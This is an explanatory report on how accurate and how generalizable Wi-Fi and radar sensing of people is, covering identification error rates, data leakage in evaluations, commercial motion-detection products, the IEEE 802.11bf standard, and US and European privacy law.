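An accuracy of 80% among 100 people is more impressive than 89% among six. The KIT team showed how much the number of people matters when it reimplemented some of the older methods and tested them on its own recordings. In these tests, FreeSense was 69% accurate with six people and much less accurate as the group grew. LW-WiID was 100% accurate with 50 people and still did very well on the full set.

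This comparison is also evidence of sensing uplift. FreeSense uses hand-designed processing and matches each new recording against stored examples, while LW-WiID uses a neural network. Both were tested on the same recordings, and LW-WiID's advantage was largest when there were many people to tell apart. However, FreeSense is an old method, and a newer one without neural networks might do better than it did. FreeSense was also so slow that the team could not repeat its largest tests as often as the others.

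Nearly all of these systems need radio recordings of a person before they can recognise that person. XModal-ID (2019), one of the 24, instead used video footage as its reference and identified people through a wall. It was right 80% of the time with six people.

### People who are not on the list

All the accuracies in the table come from closed-set identification, where every person tested is already on the system's list. This is a reasonable model of a household but not of a street, where almost no one would be on the list.

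Todt and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test their network on people outside its training data. If 10,000 strangers walked past, the network would identify each one as one of the 161 participants. If those errors were spread evenly, it would record each participant as passing about 62 times, even though none of them had been there.

Open-set identification adds the answer "nobody on the list". Usually, the system scores its confidence in each match and rejects anyone who scores below a threshold. A stricter threshold rejects more strangers but also misses more of the people the system is meant to find. Closed-set accuracy doesn't show how good this tradeoff will be, since a network can separate 161 people perfectly and still give a very high score to a stranger who resembles one of them.

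Bhatia and colleagues tested this by removing 31 of their 154 people, training a new network on the other 123, and checking whether its confidence would expose the 31 as strangers. The network correctly named people it was trained on 78.7% of the time, about as often as before. But given one recording of a known person and one of a stranger, it was more confident about the known person only about three times in four (chance would be half). After a minute of signal, the system's top five names included the right one 99% of the time, provided the person was in the training data. The researchers conclude that the system could produce a shortlist of likely names but should not decide by itself who someone is.

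BFI might do better than this, as it did in the closed-set tests. BFId provides no evidence either way.

### One wanted person among 10,000

Even a good open-set system can raise far more false alarms than correct ones when it searches a crowd for one person. In an invented example, 10,000 people pass a building in a day, and one of them is wanted. The system raises an alarm for the wanted person 99% of the time (its hit rate) and for 1% of everybody else (its false-match rate).

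On average the system will raise 0.99 true alarms and $9{,}999 \times 0.01 \approx 100$ false ones. So when an alarm sounds, the chance that it has found the right person is just under 1%, even though it would be natural to describe the system as 99% accurate. In general, if $p$ is the share of passers-by who are wanted, $h$ the hit rate and $f$ the false-match rate, then

$$P(\text{wanted} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{hp}{hp + f(1-p)}$$

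When $p$ is tiny, false alarms far outnumber true ones unless $f$ is also tiny. For even half the alarms to be correct here, the false-match rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. Showing that a system had a rate this low would take around 30,000 recordings of strangers with no false matches. BFId's main test had about 1,260 recordings, none of them of strangers.

The same invented system looks very different in a small group:

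| People passing, one of them wanted | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 84% |
| 500 | 0.99 | 5 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 100 | 1% |

Radio identification is therefore a more realistic threat in a home or small office than on a busy street, because the same few people return every day and someone who controls the building has many chances to record them.

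A system that raises a hundred false alarms can still be useful. It narrows 10,000 people down to about 101, and a police force with cameras and enough officers could check those. Todt and colleagues worry about authoritarian governments tracking protesters, and such a government may accept stopping a hundred innocent people to find the one it wants. A burglar or a stalker has fewer ways to tell the true alarm from the false ones.

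The system also doesn't have to know anyone's name. Todt and colleagues define identification as linking two recordings of the same person, much as a commuter recognises a stranger who takes the same bus every morning. Such a link can do harm if one of the recordings comes from a protest. False matches are still a problem, because comparing every recording with every other creates far more opportunities for them than looking for one person does.

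### Who bears the errors

The example assumed that every innocent passer-by has the same 1% chance of setting off the alarm. In real systems, that chance varies from person to person. *SoK: Security Evaluation of Wi-Fi CSI Biometrics* (Braga, Rocha and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, argues that average accuracy hides this variation. Of the 16 studies it compares, 10 left out the standard measures of how often a system accepts the wrong person or rejects the right one. That count slightly overstates the problem, since several of the 16 were about gestures or pose, where those measures don't apply.

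The reviewers also ran their own test, on 20 people who held a palm about 5 centimetres above an antenna. A neural network had the lowest average error, 0.14% when each person's threshold was set so that wrong acceptances and wrong rejections were equally common. But that threshold varied widely from person to person and was extreme for 14 of the 20, so any single threshold would have been too lax for some and too strict for others. A random forest, an older kind of learned model, had twice the average error, but only two people needed extreme thresholds.

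The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, can show how unevenly errors are spread across people. It is 0% when everyone has an equal share of the errors and approaches 100% when one person has them all. For wrong acceptances, it was 55% with the neural network and 40% with the random forest. Some of that difference could be chance, because a very accurate system makes too few errors to spread evenly. The test also used a palm held still over an antenna, which is very different from sensing someone walking past a router.

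But Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in people walking. In the home test where Wi-Fi averaged 38.9% on an unfamiliar path, it correctly identified only 7 of the 19 people more than half the time. It also repeatedly mistook several people for the same two participants. If a street system behaved like this, someone whose signal resembled the wanted person's would probably trigger an alarm every time they walked by, and the operator might well take the repeated alarms as confirmation that the system had found the right person.

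## Do the results hold in a new building?

Most of the high scores in radio sensing come from tests on rooms, people and devices that were in the model's training data. The average pose error of Chen and Guo's model doubled in a room it wasn't trained on. The BFId network was 99.5% accurate from a viewpoint used in training, but usually scored under 5% from a new one. Someone using such a system covertly would face several of these changes at once, because they could rarely train it in the target's home. Tests on held-out rooms and devices suggest that a Wi-Fi model loses most of its accuracy on detailed tasks when it is moved, and much less on coarse ones. Pretraining on far more data has so far recovered only a small part of the loss.

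### Why a model learns the room

Subtracting the steady part of the signal doesn't remove the room's effect, even though the furniture doesn't move. The part of the received power that reveals motion is $2|S||D|\cos\varphi$, in which the moving route $D$ multiplies the steady routes $S$. When the same person makes the same gesture in another room, $S$ is different, which changes the size and timing of the swings in power. $D$ also changes, because some of the signal reflected by the body bounces off the walls before it reaches the receiver.

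Training adjusts a network to use any pattern that predicts the labels, whether it comes from the body or the room. If volunteers always sat down in the same corner, a network could recognise sitting by recognising the corner. The signal also varies with the person and the device. According to Wang and colleagues, two people doing the same thing in the same spot may produce quite different signals.

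In *RePos*, Hou and Ohtsuki (2026) measured how strong these marks are. They trained a simple classifier on MM-Fi, a public dataset of 40 people in four rooms, to tell recordings made in the fourth room from those made in the other three. It was right about 87% of the time from raw CSI, where guessing would give 50%. It did almost as well with the features their pose network had extracted from the CSI, so the network had removed very little information about the room. But each room had its own volunteers, so the classifier may have been recognising people as well as rooms.

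### How a random split inflates the score

Researchers usually test a model on recordings they held back from training. If they choose those recordings at random, the test can be much easier than it looks.

The problem is worst when the clips overlap. Suppose researchers cut a long recording into two-second clips that start one second apart, then randomly assign 80% of the clips to training. Each clip shares its first half with the clip before it and its second half with the clip after. About 96% of the test clips will have at least one of these neighbours in the training set, and 64% will have both. The model will have trained on all the data in that 64%, so it can score well on those clips by memorizing them.

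This is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test gets into the training. It affected UT-HAR, the first public CSI dataset for activity recognition. *SenseFi* (2022), a benchmark of learned models for Wi-Fi sensing, notes that UT-HAR's samples were cut from continuous recordings with a sliding window, which repeated a lot of data among them. *From Activity Recognition to Shift Detection* (2026) warns of "severe data leakage" from shuffling such windows. It instead divides each recording into four consecutive blocks and splits each block in time order.

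Splitting by time removes most of the copying, but the training and test clips still show the same person in the same room during the same session. The score is then a fair estimate for that room but weak evidence about any other. To estimate performance in a new building, researchers have to hold back whole rooms, people or devices from training.

*Rethinking RSSI for WiFi Sensing* shows how much results can differ between the two kinds of test. The task was to recognise six hand gestures, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. In the stricter test, the researchers trained on data from one location and one receiver and tested on data from all the others.

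| Input | Random split | New locations and receivers |
|---|---|---|
| Signal strength (RSS) | 75.3% | 50.7% |
| CSI, best method | 93.9% | 76.7% |
| CSI, converted to a profile of body speeds | 85.0% | 42.2% |

The speed profile did worst in the stricter test, although its designers meant it to depend on the person's movement rather than the surroundings. It normally combines several receivers, so training it on one may have put it at a disadvantage. The stricter test also had only 5,224 training samples, compared with about 116,000 in the random split. Some of each drop therefore comes from having less data, so the table overstates the effect of the move.

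### A limit on the error in a new place

Learning theory has a standard inequality for this situation. If $h$ is a trained model, $\varepsilon_S(h)$ its error rate in the old place and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ its error rate in the new one, then

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + d(S,T) + e_{\min}$$

A model's error in the new place is at most the sum of its error in the old place, the distance $d$ between the two places, and a term $e_{\min}$ that no training can remove. Two models of the same type may disagree more often in one place than in the other, and $d$ is the largest such difference for any pair. The last term, $e_{\min}$, is the lowest total error across both places that any single model of that type can achieve.

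To prove the inequality, let $h^*$ be the model that achieves $e_{\min}$. In the new place, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where $h$ and $h^*$ disagree. They disagree there at a rate at most $d$ higher than in the old place. In the old place, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these bounds gives the inequality.

A better score in the old room reduces only the first term. A model with 1% error there could still have almost any error elsewhere if $d$ is large. The last term grows when the same signal means different things in the two places, for example if sitting down in one room produces a pattern that looks like walking in the other. No single model can then be right in both. The inequality gives only an upper limit on the error, so a model may do much better, and the limit provides no guarantee once the right-hand side exceeds 1.

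*Generalization Theory for Through-the-Wall Radar Human Activity Recognition* (Gao, 2026) derives a version for radar that works through walls. It adds a term for model complexity, because a complex model can fit a limited set of recordings too closely. It also splits the distance between the two settings into separate parts for a new person, a new viewing angle and a new wall.

Each part has a physical cause. People differ in build, posture and speed. The angle matters because radar registers only movement along its line of sight. Someone walking at 60 degrees to that line produces half the frequency shift of someone walking straight towards the radar, and when someone walks across it, their torso produces almost none. A different wall changes how much the signal weakens, how long it is delayed and how much clutter and noise come back with it.

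This division is useful for designing tests. An evaluator can measure one part of the distance by changing only the wall and keeping the same volunteers and angle, whereas changing everything gives only the total. But the model behind the theory is simplified, assuming, for instance, that everyone takes the same time to perform a given activity.

### A new device

The CSI-Bench dataset is meant to reflect real use better than laboratory recordings do. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) describes it as covering 26 real environments, including homes and offices, and 16 device types.

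*CSI-Agent* (Zhao, Liu and Wang, 2026) used it to test whether a language model could help a sensing system adapt. The system had to recognise five activities. The scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, penalises both missed and false detections, and weights each activity equally. Random guessing among five equally common activities would score about 0.2.

| Method | Labelled examples from the new setting | Familiar conditions | New device | New pairing of person and place |
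|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | None | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| SimCLR | None | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| CSI-Agent | One per activity | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| CSI-Agent | Five per activity | Not given | 0.48 | 0.39 |

CORAL had the best score in familiar conditions but performed close to chance on two smart-home devices that were missing from its training data. This happened even though it is designed for such changes and had already been adjusted with unlabelled recordings from the new devices. Training on data from real homes is therefore not enough to make a model work in other homes or on other equipment, and a score of 0.98 on a realistic dataset can be as misleading as one from a laboratory.

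In CSI-Agent, conventional programs summarise how well a few fixed corrections seem to work for each activity. The language model uses these summaries to pick one correction per activity, and another program can overrule the choice. The model never reads the radio signal itself. A single recording would take up about 112,000 tokens, the units of text that such models process.

With one labelled example per activity, this recovered about a tenth of the performance CORAL had lost on the new devices. SimCLR, a pretraining method, did almost as well with no examples from the new devices. The agent was much more effective on some other datasets. In the best case, it scored 0.80 in a new room with one example of each of 50 hand signs, while the best other method scored 0.29.

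Most of this improvement came from the signal processing around the language model. Across five tests on four datasets, CSI-Agent averaged 0.49 and the best competing system averaged 0.32. When the researchers replaced the language model with a fixed rule, CSI-Agent averaged 0.46. Four different language models gave averages within half a percentage point of one another, so a more capable one would probably add little to this design.

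The need for labelled examples is also a serious obstacle to covert use, because an observer would need recordings from the target's home and would have to know what the person was doing during each one.

An operator might not notice that the system had stopped working. In a preliminary experiment, Zhao, Liu and Wang tested a standard network in new settings. Between 50% and 69% of the predictions it made with more than 90% confidence were wrong.

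### A new room

Hou and Ohtsuki built RePos to estimate pose in rooms absent from its training data. One part estimates the body's shape relative to the pelvis, and another estimates where the pelvis is. They trained it on three of MM-Fi's rooms and tested it in the fourth. They compared it with four earlier methods, including Chen and Guo's, and with RePos-D, a version of their own network that estimates the body's shape and the pelvis's position together.

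| Method, all 27 activities | Average joint error | Pelvis error | Joint error after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RePos | 29.6 cm | 26.1 cm | 10.2 cm |
| Chen and Guo | 33.0 cm | 30.8 cm | 10.5 cm |
| Three other earlier methods | 34.8–36.1 cm | 32.5–33.2 cm | 10.6–12.2 cm |
| RePos-D | 37.0 cm | 33.9 cm | 10.3 cm |

RePos reduced the joint error by about 10% compared with the best earlier method, and by about 21% when the test included only the 14 everyday activities. Nearly all of the improvement came from locating the pelvis more accurately.

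RePos-D came last here, but it had the lowest error of any published Wi-Fi method, 8.7 centimetres, on another dataset, where training and testing took place in the same setting. Because the datasets differ, the gap between the two errors doesn't measure how much accuracy the method loses in a new setting. Still, the results show that the most accurate method in a familiar room can be a poor choice for an unfamiliar one.

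Even the improved pelvis estimate contains little evidence of tracking. Volunteers stood in nearly the same spot within each room. In the dataset's coordinates, their spot in the fourth room was about 28 centimetres from the average position in the training rooms, but RePos's average estimate shifted by only 1.3 centimetres. The network was mostly repeating the position it had learned, and its 26-centimetre error is roughly the difference between those two shifts. Hou and Ohtsuki acknowledge this and say their result shouldn't be read as a test of tracking people who roam freely.

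Estimates of body shape seem to remain about as accurate in a new building, since the error after alignment stays near 10 centimetres for almost every method. Hou and Ohtsuki attribute this to people taking the same poses for the same activities in any room. A network can therefore also score well by outputting a typical pose, as Chen and Guo's results already suggested. Wrist positions, which are hard to guess, were still off by 28 to 29 centimetres after alignment.

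With labelled recordings of one person in the fourth room, RePos's error on the other people there fell from 29.1 to 24.3 centimetres. The earlier methods' errors fell to between 24.4 and 25.4 centimetres, so a little local data removed almost all of RePos's advantage. Collecting those labels required a camera system in the room.

### Is more data closing the gap?

In *Scale What Counts, Mask What Matters*, Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested whether pretraining on as much varied data as possible would work for Wi-Fi sensing, as it did for language and images. They combined 14 public datasets into 1.3 million samples and pretrained a network to fill in hidden parts of each sample, much as Chen and Guo had. They then trained it for each task and compared it with a network trained only on the labelled data.

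The table gives accuracy without pretraining, then with it.

| Task | Familiar conditions | New person | New room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise 55 activities | 76.4% → 77.6% | 18.5% → 31.1% | 6.8% → 19.8% |
| Recognise 9 gestures | 91.5% → 91.5% | 54.7% → 67.5% | 33.5% → 41.2% |
| Recognise activities with several people present | 47.8% → 42.5% | 39.4% → 45.7% | 37.7% → 47.3% |
| Identify 11 walkers | 96.2% → 98.6% | Not applicable | 50.4% → 66.1% |

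In another test, the 11 walkers followed a path that was absent from training, and pretraining raised accuracy from 92.7% to 94.9%. Identification held up far better than in Xu and colleagues' home test, perhaps because six receivers recorded each walk from different positions. Including this test, pretraining added 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points to accuracy whenever the person, path or room was new.

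These are real gains, and pretraining helped most where the models were weakest. But accuracy in a new room is still far below accuracy in a familiar one. For the 55 activities, the gap between the two shrank from 70 points to 58. Pretraining closed 17% of the gap on that task, 13% on gestures and 29% on identification. (The third row is a poor guide, because the pretrained network did better in the new room than in familiar conditions.)

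Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the amount of pretraining data and showed no sign of levelling off, so each further gain of the same size requires ten times as much data. On gestures, pretraining on a hundredth of the data gave about the same accuracy as no pretraining. Using the full collection instead added 7.7 points in a new room, or about 4 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, matching the 91.5% from familiar conditions would take another thirteen tenfold increases. That is too far to extrapolate reliably, but it suggests that more of the same data won't be enough.

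A network with nearly six times as many parameters didn't help much either, improving gesture recognition by less than a percentage point. Jiang and colleagues conclude that data is the bottleneck.

The number of rooms may matter more than the number of samples. The rooms in the paper's descriptions of the 14 datasets add up to only about 40, and many samples are overlapping clips or different antennas' recordings of the same moment. A model that must work in any room needs examples from many rooms, and 1.3 million samples from 40 rooms may help little more than a much smaller number would. The MIT team's through-wall radar network, trained on recordings from 50 places, did work in new ones. But variety was probably only part of the reason, because its radar could also separate a person from the walls by distance, which ordinary Wi-Fi does poorly.

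Larger datasets are therefore narrowing the gap slowly. Data from thousands of homes might narrow it much faster, but Jiang and colleagues note that privacy and logistics make such data hard to gather. Frequency also limits the benefit of pretraining, which was 0.3 points in a new room when they pretrained only on 5-gigahertz recordings and tested activity recognition at 2.4 gigahertz.

### Which inferences survive a move

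Fall detection is one of the coarser tasks, since it requires only a yes or no about a large, sudden movement. It also has the best results in unfamiliar rooms. In *Robust Cross-Domain WiFi Fall Detection via Physics-Driven Attention-Enhanced Transformers*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 22 volunteers who staged falls and did ordinary things such as sitting down. With a random split, their network was right 99.5% of the time. The table shows the network's results in places left out of training.

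| Place left out | Events | Accuracy | Always answering "no fall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living room A | 248 | 88.3% | 63% |
| Lecture room | 205 | 91.7% | 53% |
| Living room C, clear signal path | 85 | 98.8% | 53% |
| Living room C, blocked signal path | 85 | 92.9% | 58% |

The paper's abstract reports the best of the four results, 98.8%, or one mistake in 85 events. It also reports 97.6% for a blocked path, but that network had trained on other recordings from the same place. In living room A, errors rose from about one event in 200 to one in nine. That error rate would be a serious weakness in an alarm for older people, though the network still did far better than guessing.

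Even coarse tasks don't automatically work in a new building. A standard image-recognition network, adapted to the same recordings, scored 69.0% in living room A, barely above the 63% from always answering "no fall". Wang, Pan and colleagues raised the score to 78.1% by rescaling each recording separately and training on artificially altered recordings. Suppressing the static parts of the signal raised it to 82.4%, and additions to the network raised it to 88.3%.

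*WISE-HAR* (Arshad, Zahra and Shahzad, 2026) reports an even smaller loss on another coarse task, distinguishing between an empty room, someone walking, and someone walking while waving their arms. Accuracy fell by 1.37 percentage points when an obstacle blocked the direct path and by 2.07 with a different antenna. However, each test set held only 45 or 46 recordings, so a single recording changes accuracy by about 2.2 points, and differences this small could easily be chance.

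Presence detection should transfer to a new building at least as well as fall detection, because any movement changes the signal whatever the room looks like. Wi-Vi could tell an empty room from an occupied one in two office buildings without a neural network. Identification transfers much less reliably. Even after pretraining on 1.3 million samples, the network misidentified a third of walks in a new room, although every walker was one of only 11 people it had to choose from.

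## What is in use outside the laboratory, and under what rules?

Companies sell the inferences that work most reliably in an unfamiliar building. Home routers detect movement, care devices detect falls or track breathing during sleep, and police and rescue radars detect people behind walls or under rubble. Identification and pose estimation from Wi-Fi remain mostly in the laboratory. The law places substantial limits on police sensing of homes and, in Europe, on biometric identification. It places far fewer limits on private use of Wi-Fi to detect movement.

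### Motion detection at home

Comcast (2026) launched WiFi Motion across the United States in August as part of a free package for internet customers with its newer routers. Customers have to opt in, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). They choose up to three stationary devices, and each one forms an oval sensing area with the router. According to Comcast's FAQ, the app shows which device sensed movement but not exactly where the movement was, and it lists seven days of past events. Comcast says the feature does not identify individuals.

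The FAQ contains no accuracy figure, and Comcast does not guarantee performance. A support article that Comcast wrote for an earlier preview indicates the likely errors. Customers can filter out pets of up to about 40 pounds, but the filter relies on the size of the signal change, so it may also ignore a small child. Larger dogs may still set off notifications. Comcast suggests lower sensitivity for homes that share walls with neighbours, but warns that the lowest setting may miss movement that matters.

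That last piece of advice implies that the router can detect people next door, who have not opted in. Opting in also does not require the agreement of everyone in the home, so whoever controls the account can see when a partner or lodger moves about.

Comcast says it does not monitor the motion data, but its terms allow it to disclose the data "to third parties without further notice to you". The clause covers any law enforcement investigation, legal disputes involving Comcast, and court orders or subpoenas. Because it lists investigations separately from court orders, it does not limit disclosure to what a court has compelled, although all disclosure is "subject to applicable law". The Next Web's *Comcast is turning tens of millions of routers into motion detectors* reported that the clause was still in the terms after the launch.

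### How well motion detection works

The most detailed figures come from Origin, a company whose software runs on more than 10 million routers and 100 million smart bulbs. *Scaling WiFi Sensing to Millions of Commodity Devices for Ubiquitous Home Monitoring* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes Origin's system and the company's own tests, so the results are not independent.

The basic detector does not use a neural network. If $G(t)$ is the signal's power at time $t$, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the system measures how closely each reading resembles one taken a moment $\tau$ earlier:

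$$\rho(\tau) = \frac{E[G(t)\,G(t-\tau)] - \mu^2}{\sigma^2}$$

In a still room, the readings vary only from random noise, so $\rho$ is close to zero. A moving body changes the power gradually, which makes neighbouring readings similar and raises $\rho$. The system reports motion when $\rho$ passes a fixed threshold. It does not need to learn the characteristics of each room, which helps explain why motion detection transfers to new homes much better than identification does.

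The system detected 92.61% of human motion in 15 homes across 11 US states over two years. This figure is a detection rate, which does not account for false alarms, though the paper's abstract calls it "accuracy".

Machine learning was useful mainly for reducing false alarms. Pets, robot vacuums and fans also disturb the signal, and 63.1% of non-human movement initially caused a false alarm. Zhu and colleagues cut this to 8.4% with a fairly simple classifier trained on features such as stride length and walking speed. They tested it on each of seven homes after training it on the other six. This is rare evidence of sensing uplift in real homes, though the baseline was the company's own detector, which was not designed to tell people from pets.

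Each sample in that test lasted six seconds. A robot vacuum running for half an hour would produce 300 samples, and at the average error rate the classifier would mistake about 25 of them for a person. The product therefore combines results over time before it sends an alert.

### Care monitors

Several care products use radar, which can measure finer movements than a home router can. Vayyar, an Israeli company, sells a wall-mounted radar that raises an alarm when someone falls. Google's second-generation Nest Hub has a small radar that tracks the movement and breathing of a person sleeping beside it. Both products work within a single room, and Zhu and colleagues note that such high-frequency radars generally need a clear line of sight.

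A fall alarm has to be accurate because real falls are rare. If an older person sits or lies down 30 times a day and the monitor mistakes 1% of those movements for falls, it would raise about 110 false alarms a year, probably far more than the number of real falls. Wang, Pan and colleagues' Wi-Fi system had an overall error rate well above 1% in its hardest unfamiliar room.

### Radars for police, soldiers and rescuers

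The Range-R is a handheld through-wall radar sold to US police. An officer holds it against a wall, and it shows whether anything is moving on the other side and how far away it is. It can detect breathing but does not produce a picture. The Israeli company Camero sells armies and police forces larger radars that show where people are behind a wall.

Rescue radars detect the tiny movements of trapped people, who may be unconscious. FINDER, developed by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the US Department of Homeland Security, detects heartbeats and breathing. After the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, rescuers used it to find four men alive under rubble. The rescue showed that the method can work in a disaster, but one success cannot show how often such a radar misses people or raises false alarms. Public figures on both kinds of error are scarce for rescue, police and military radars.

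### Why most products stop at presence and motion

| Inference | In the laboratory | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Motion or presence | Wi-Vi always recognised an empty room | Origin's system detected 92.61% of human motion in homes |
| Falls | 88.3–98.8% accuracy from Wi-Fi in places left out of training | Radar alarms that cover one room |
| Several people | Poses of three people at once, with an average error of 10.5 cm | Origin's system separated two people who were near different devices |
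| Identity | 99.5% accuracy among 161 known people | Neither Comcast's feature nor Origin's system names anyone |

Two reasons for the gap are that accuracy drops in new rooms and that customers put routers and smart plugs where it suits them. When Zhu and colleagues placed devices 3 to 18.7 metres from a router in an office, sensing became much worse beyond about 10 metres, and the farthest device lost its connection. Movement far from the line between router and device was also harder to detect. Adding a second device enlarged the covered area considerably. Extra devices work well for motion detection because any one of them can raise the alert, but they would not help a BFId-style network, which has to train on each viewpoint.

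Even Origin still has trouble tracking several people in one room. Its engineers could track two people in separate rooms by identifying which device each was near, but they say this method may fail when people gather around the same device, which they call an open problem.

Wi-Fi signals are also poorly suited to sensing. *Path to Diversity* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that Wi-Fi sends data in bursts, while sensing works best with steady measurements. A router and a laptop also keep slightly different time, which makes it hard to measure a signal's exact travel time. A motion detector that uses only changes in signal power can tolerate this much better than a system that tries to locate a person's elbow.

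There may be little demand for more detailed Wi-Fi sensing, because householders who want to know who is in the hall can use a camera and check the picture. Comcast's $15-a-month package includes a camera that distinguishes people, pets, vehicles and parcels. Covert observers have more reason to prefer Wi-Fi, but most companies do not want to sell to them openly.

These limits are partly choices that companies could change. Origin's system already calculates features of a person's gait and can show them to users. Zhu and colleagues say the system does not identify individuals but suggest adding gait recognition. Since identification is easiest in a small household, a software update could let some motion detectors tell family members apart without new equipment.

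### Who can get at the signal

CSI is hard for an outsider to obtain. Todt and colleagues cite *Enabling Ubiquitous WiFi Sensing with Beamforming Reports* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2023), which found that fewer than 6% of Wi-Fi devices in use could supply it. More than half supported BFI, a share that Todt and colleagues expect to grow.

Origin's system nevertheless uses CSI on millions of routers. The figures are compatible because the 6% describes what someone can extract from a device as sold, whereas Origin works with router suppliers and gets the measurements through the device's own software. Origin AI (2025) says that Qualcomm, Broadcom, Intel, MediaTek and other large chipmakers have begun to support sensing in current or upcoming chips. This is a vendor's claim, but it is consistent with the scale of the deployment.

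So the difficulty of getting CSI protects people much more from a stranger with a laptop than from an internet provider or router maker, and it doesn't protect them from a stranger who uses BFI instead.

### The Wi-Fi sensing standard

IEEE, the engineering organisation that writes the Wi-Fi standards, has since made sensing an official Wi-Fi function. Its amendment, 802.11bf, gives devices from different makers a common way to arrange and exchange sensing measurements. It covers frequencies between 1 and 7.125 gigahertz, which include the ordinary Wi-Fi bands, and frequencies above 45 gigahertz (IEEE 2025, summary). Ropitault, Blandino and colleagues, in *IEEE 802.11bf*, describe presence detection and monitoring inside buildings as intended uses. The standard covers how devices obtain measurements and leaves application developers to work out what those measurements show about a person.

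Work on the amendment began in 2020. The first full ballot, in early 2023, won 77.7% approval and drew 1,302 comments, according to IEEE's record of the project. By January 2025, approval had reached 98% and nobody submitted a comment. IEEE published it on 26 September 2025. Devices still have to adopt the amendment, so publication did not change the routers already in people's homes.

Privacy was in dispute for much of that time. In 2023, one commenter pointed out that the draft did not protect its sensing signals from eavesdroppers, although an earlier Wi-Fi standard for measuring distance had a way to do so. *LB272 Privacy Comments Resolution* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) proposed rejecting the comment because the group had not agreed on what "sensing privacy" meant. It also called defining the problem the group's highest priority but said the discussion should not delay the standard.

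The next year another commenter asked for either a privacy mechanism or a sentence admitting that the standard had none. *Proposed resolutions for SA104 comments* (da Silva, 2024) recommended rejecting both because the group did not agree about the effect on privacy and because the amendment used signals and exchanges already present in Wi-Fi.

The second reason is partly right. Devices were broadcasting BFI long before 802.11bf, and BFId worked without it. Wi-Fi NOW, an industry news site, quoted the analyst Dean Bubley, who could not see how the standard "realistically moves the needle for privacy concerns". But it is a weak argument against protecting existing signals that they already reveal something. The standard could also make detailed measurements available on many devices that do not supply them now, which would remove one of the main practical obstacles to sensing.

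Todt and colleagues wanted the standard either to include effective privacy protection or to drop beamforming. KIT repeated the call for safeguards in a press release that described the standard as "forthcoming", although IEEE had published it twelve days earlier.

A separate amendment on privacy, 802.11bi, followed on 23 October 2026. It grew out of work on changing a device's address so that others cannot track it from place to place, a measure that does not protect people who carry no device. IEEE's public summary describes protection against tracking and profiling of users but does not mention sensing or beamforming feedback.

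### US law on searching a home

The leading US case is *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Federal agents had pointed a thermal camera at a house in Oregon and detected heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable government searches. Police generally need a warrant to use a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by entering it. The majority also considered radar, noting that through-wall systems were already under development.

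In 2014, a federal appeals court considered police use of a through-wall radar in *United States v. Denson*. Officers in Kansas had a warrant to arrest Steven Denson, and before entering his house they used a handheld radar to check whether anyone was inside. The court said that using such a device without a search warrant raised "grave Fourth Amendment questions". It upheld the entry because the officers had enough other evidence that Denson was at home, so it did not decide whether using the radar was lawful.

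*Kyllo* leaves three large gaps. It restricts the government but not a burglar, landlord or private company, although laws against stalking or trespass may apply to them. It concerns homes, so it offers little protection to someone walking past a café. Its protection could also weaken as sensing becomes common, because a device that millions of households own may count as being in general public use. The dissenting judges warned of this in 2001, and Comcast's launch adds to the concern for motion detection, though much less for radar that can locate people precisely.

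Police may not need their own sensor if a company already holds the records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of a phone's location history from a phone company. The Court called its decision narrow, and the decision does not settle whether police need a warrant for a home's motion history. Motion history is less detailed than a phone's location history in one way, since it does not show who moved, but it comes from inside the home, where Fourth Amendment protection is strongest.

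In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), a federal appeals court held that a city-owned utility was conducting a search when it recorded homes' electricity use every 15 minutes, because the readings could reveal what people were doing indoors. The court found the search reasonable because the city was running a power grid, not investigating crime, but warned that its conclusion might be different if police had easy access to the data.

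### Who may operate a through-wall radar

US radio rules also restrict through-wall imaging, but mainly to prevent interference with other radio users. Since 2002, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has allowed only police, firefighters and emergency rescuers under state or local authority to image through walls with ultra-wideband radar, which spreads its signal over a very wide range of frequencies. Federal agencies, including the armed forces, come under a different regulator.

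A private investigator therefore cannot lawfully operate these radars under the FCC's rule. But the rule depends on the type of transmitter and does not restrict what an operator may infer. Ordinary Wi-Fi falls under other provisions, even when software uses it to detect someone behind a wall. A receiver that only picks up a neighbour's Wi-Fi does not transmit, so limits on transmitters do not apply to it.

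State privacy laws fill only part of this gap. Illinois has one of the strictest US laws on biometrics, but it does not include gait among the identifiers it covers, which are fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the eye, hand or face.

### European law on biometric data and AI

European law is broader. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines biometric data to include behavioural characteristics that can identify someone, which can cover the way a person walks. Article 9 prohibits processing such data to identify a person uniquely unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Todt and colleagues told their volunteers that the study would record such biometric data. A café that used Wi-Fi to recognise returning customers would probably need their explicit consent, even if it never learned their names.

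A sensor that reports only movement falls outside Article 9, because it does not identify anyone. The GDPR's ordinary rules still apply if the data relate to an identifiable person, as with the motion history of someone who lives alone. They do not apply to purely personal or household activity, which could exempt people who monitor their own homes. But in *Ryneš* (2014), the EU's highest court held that this exemption did not cover a home security camera that also filmed the street, and the same reasoning might apply to a sensor that also detects movement in a neighbour's flat.

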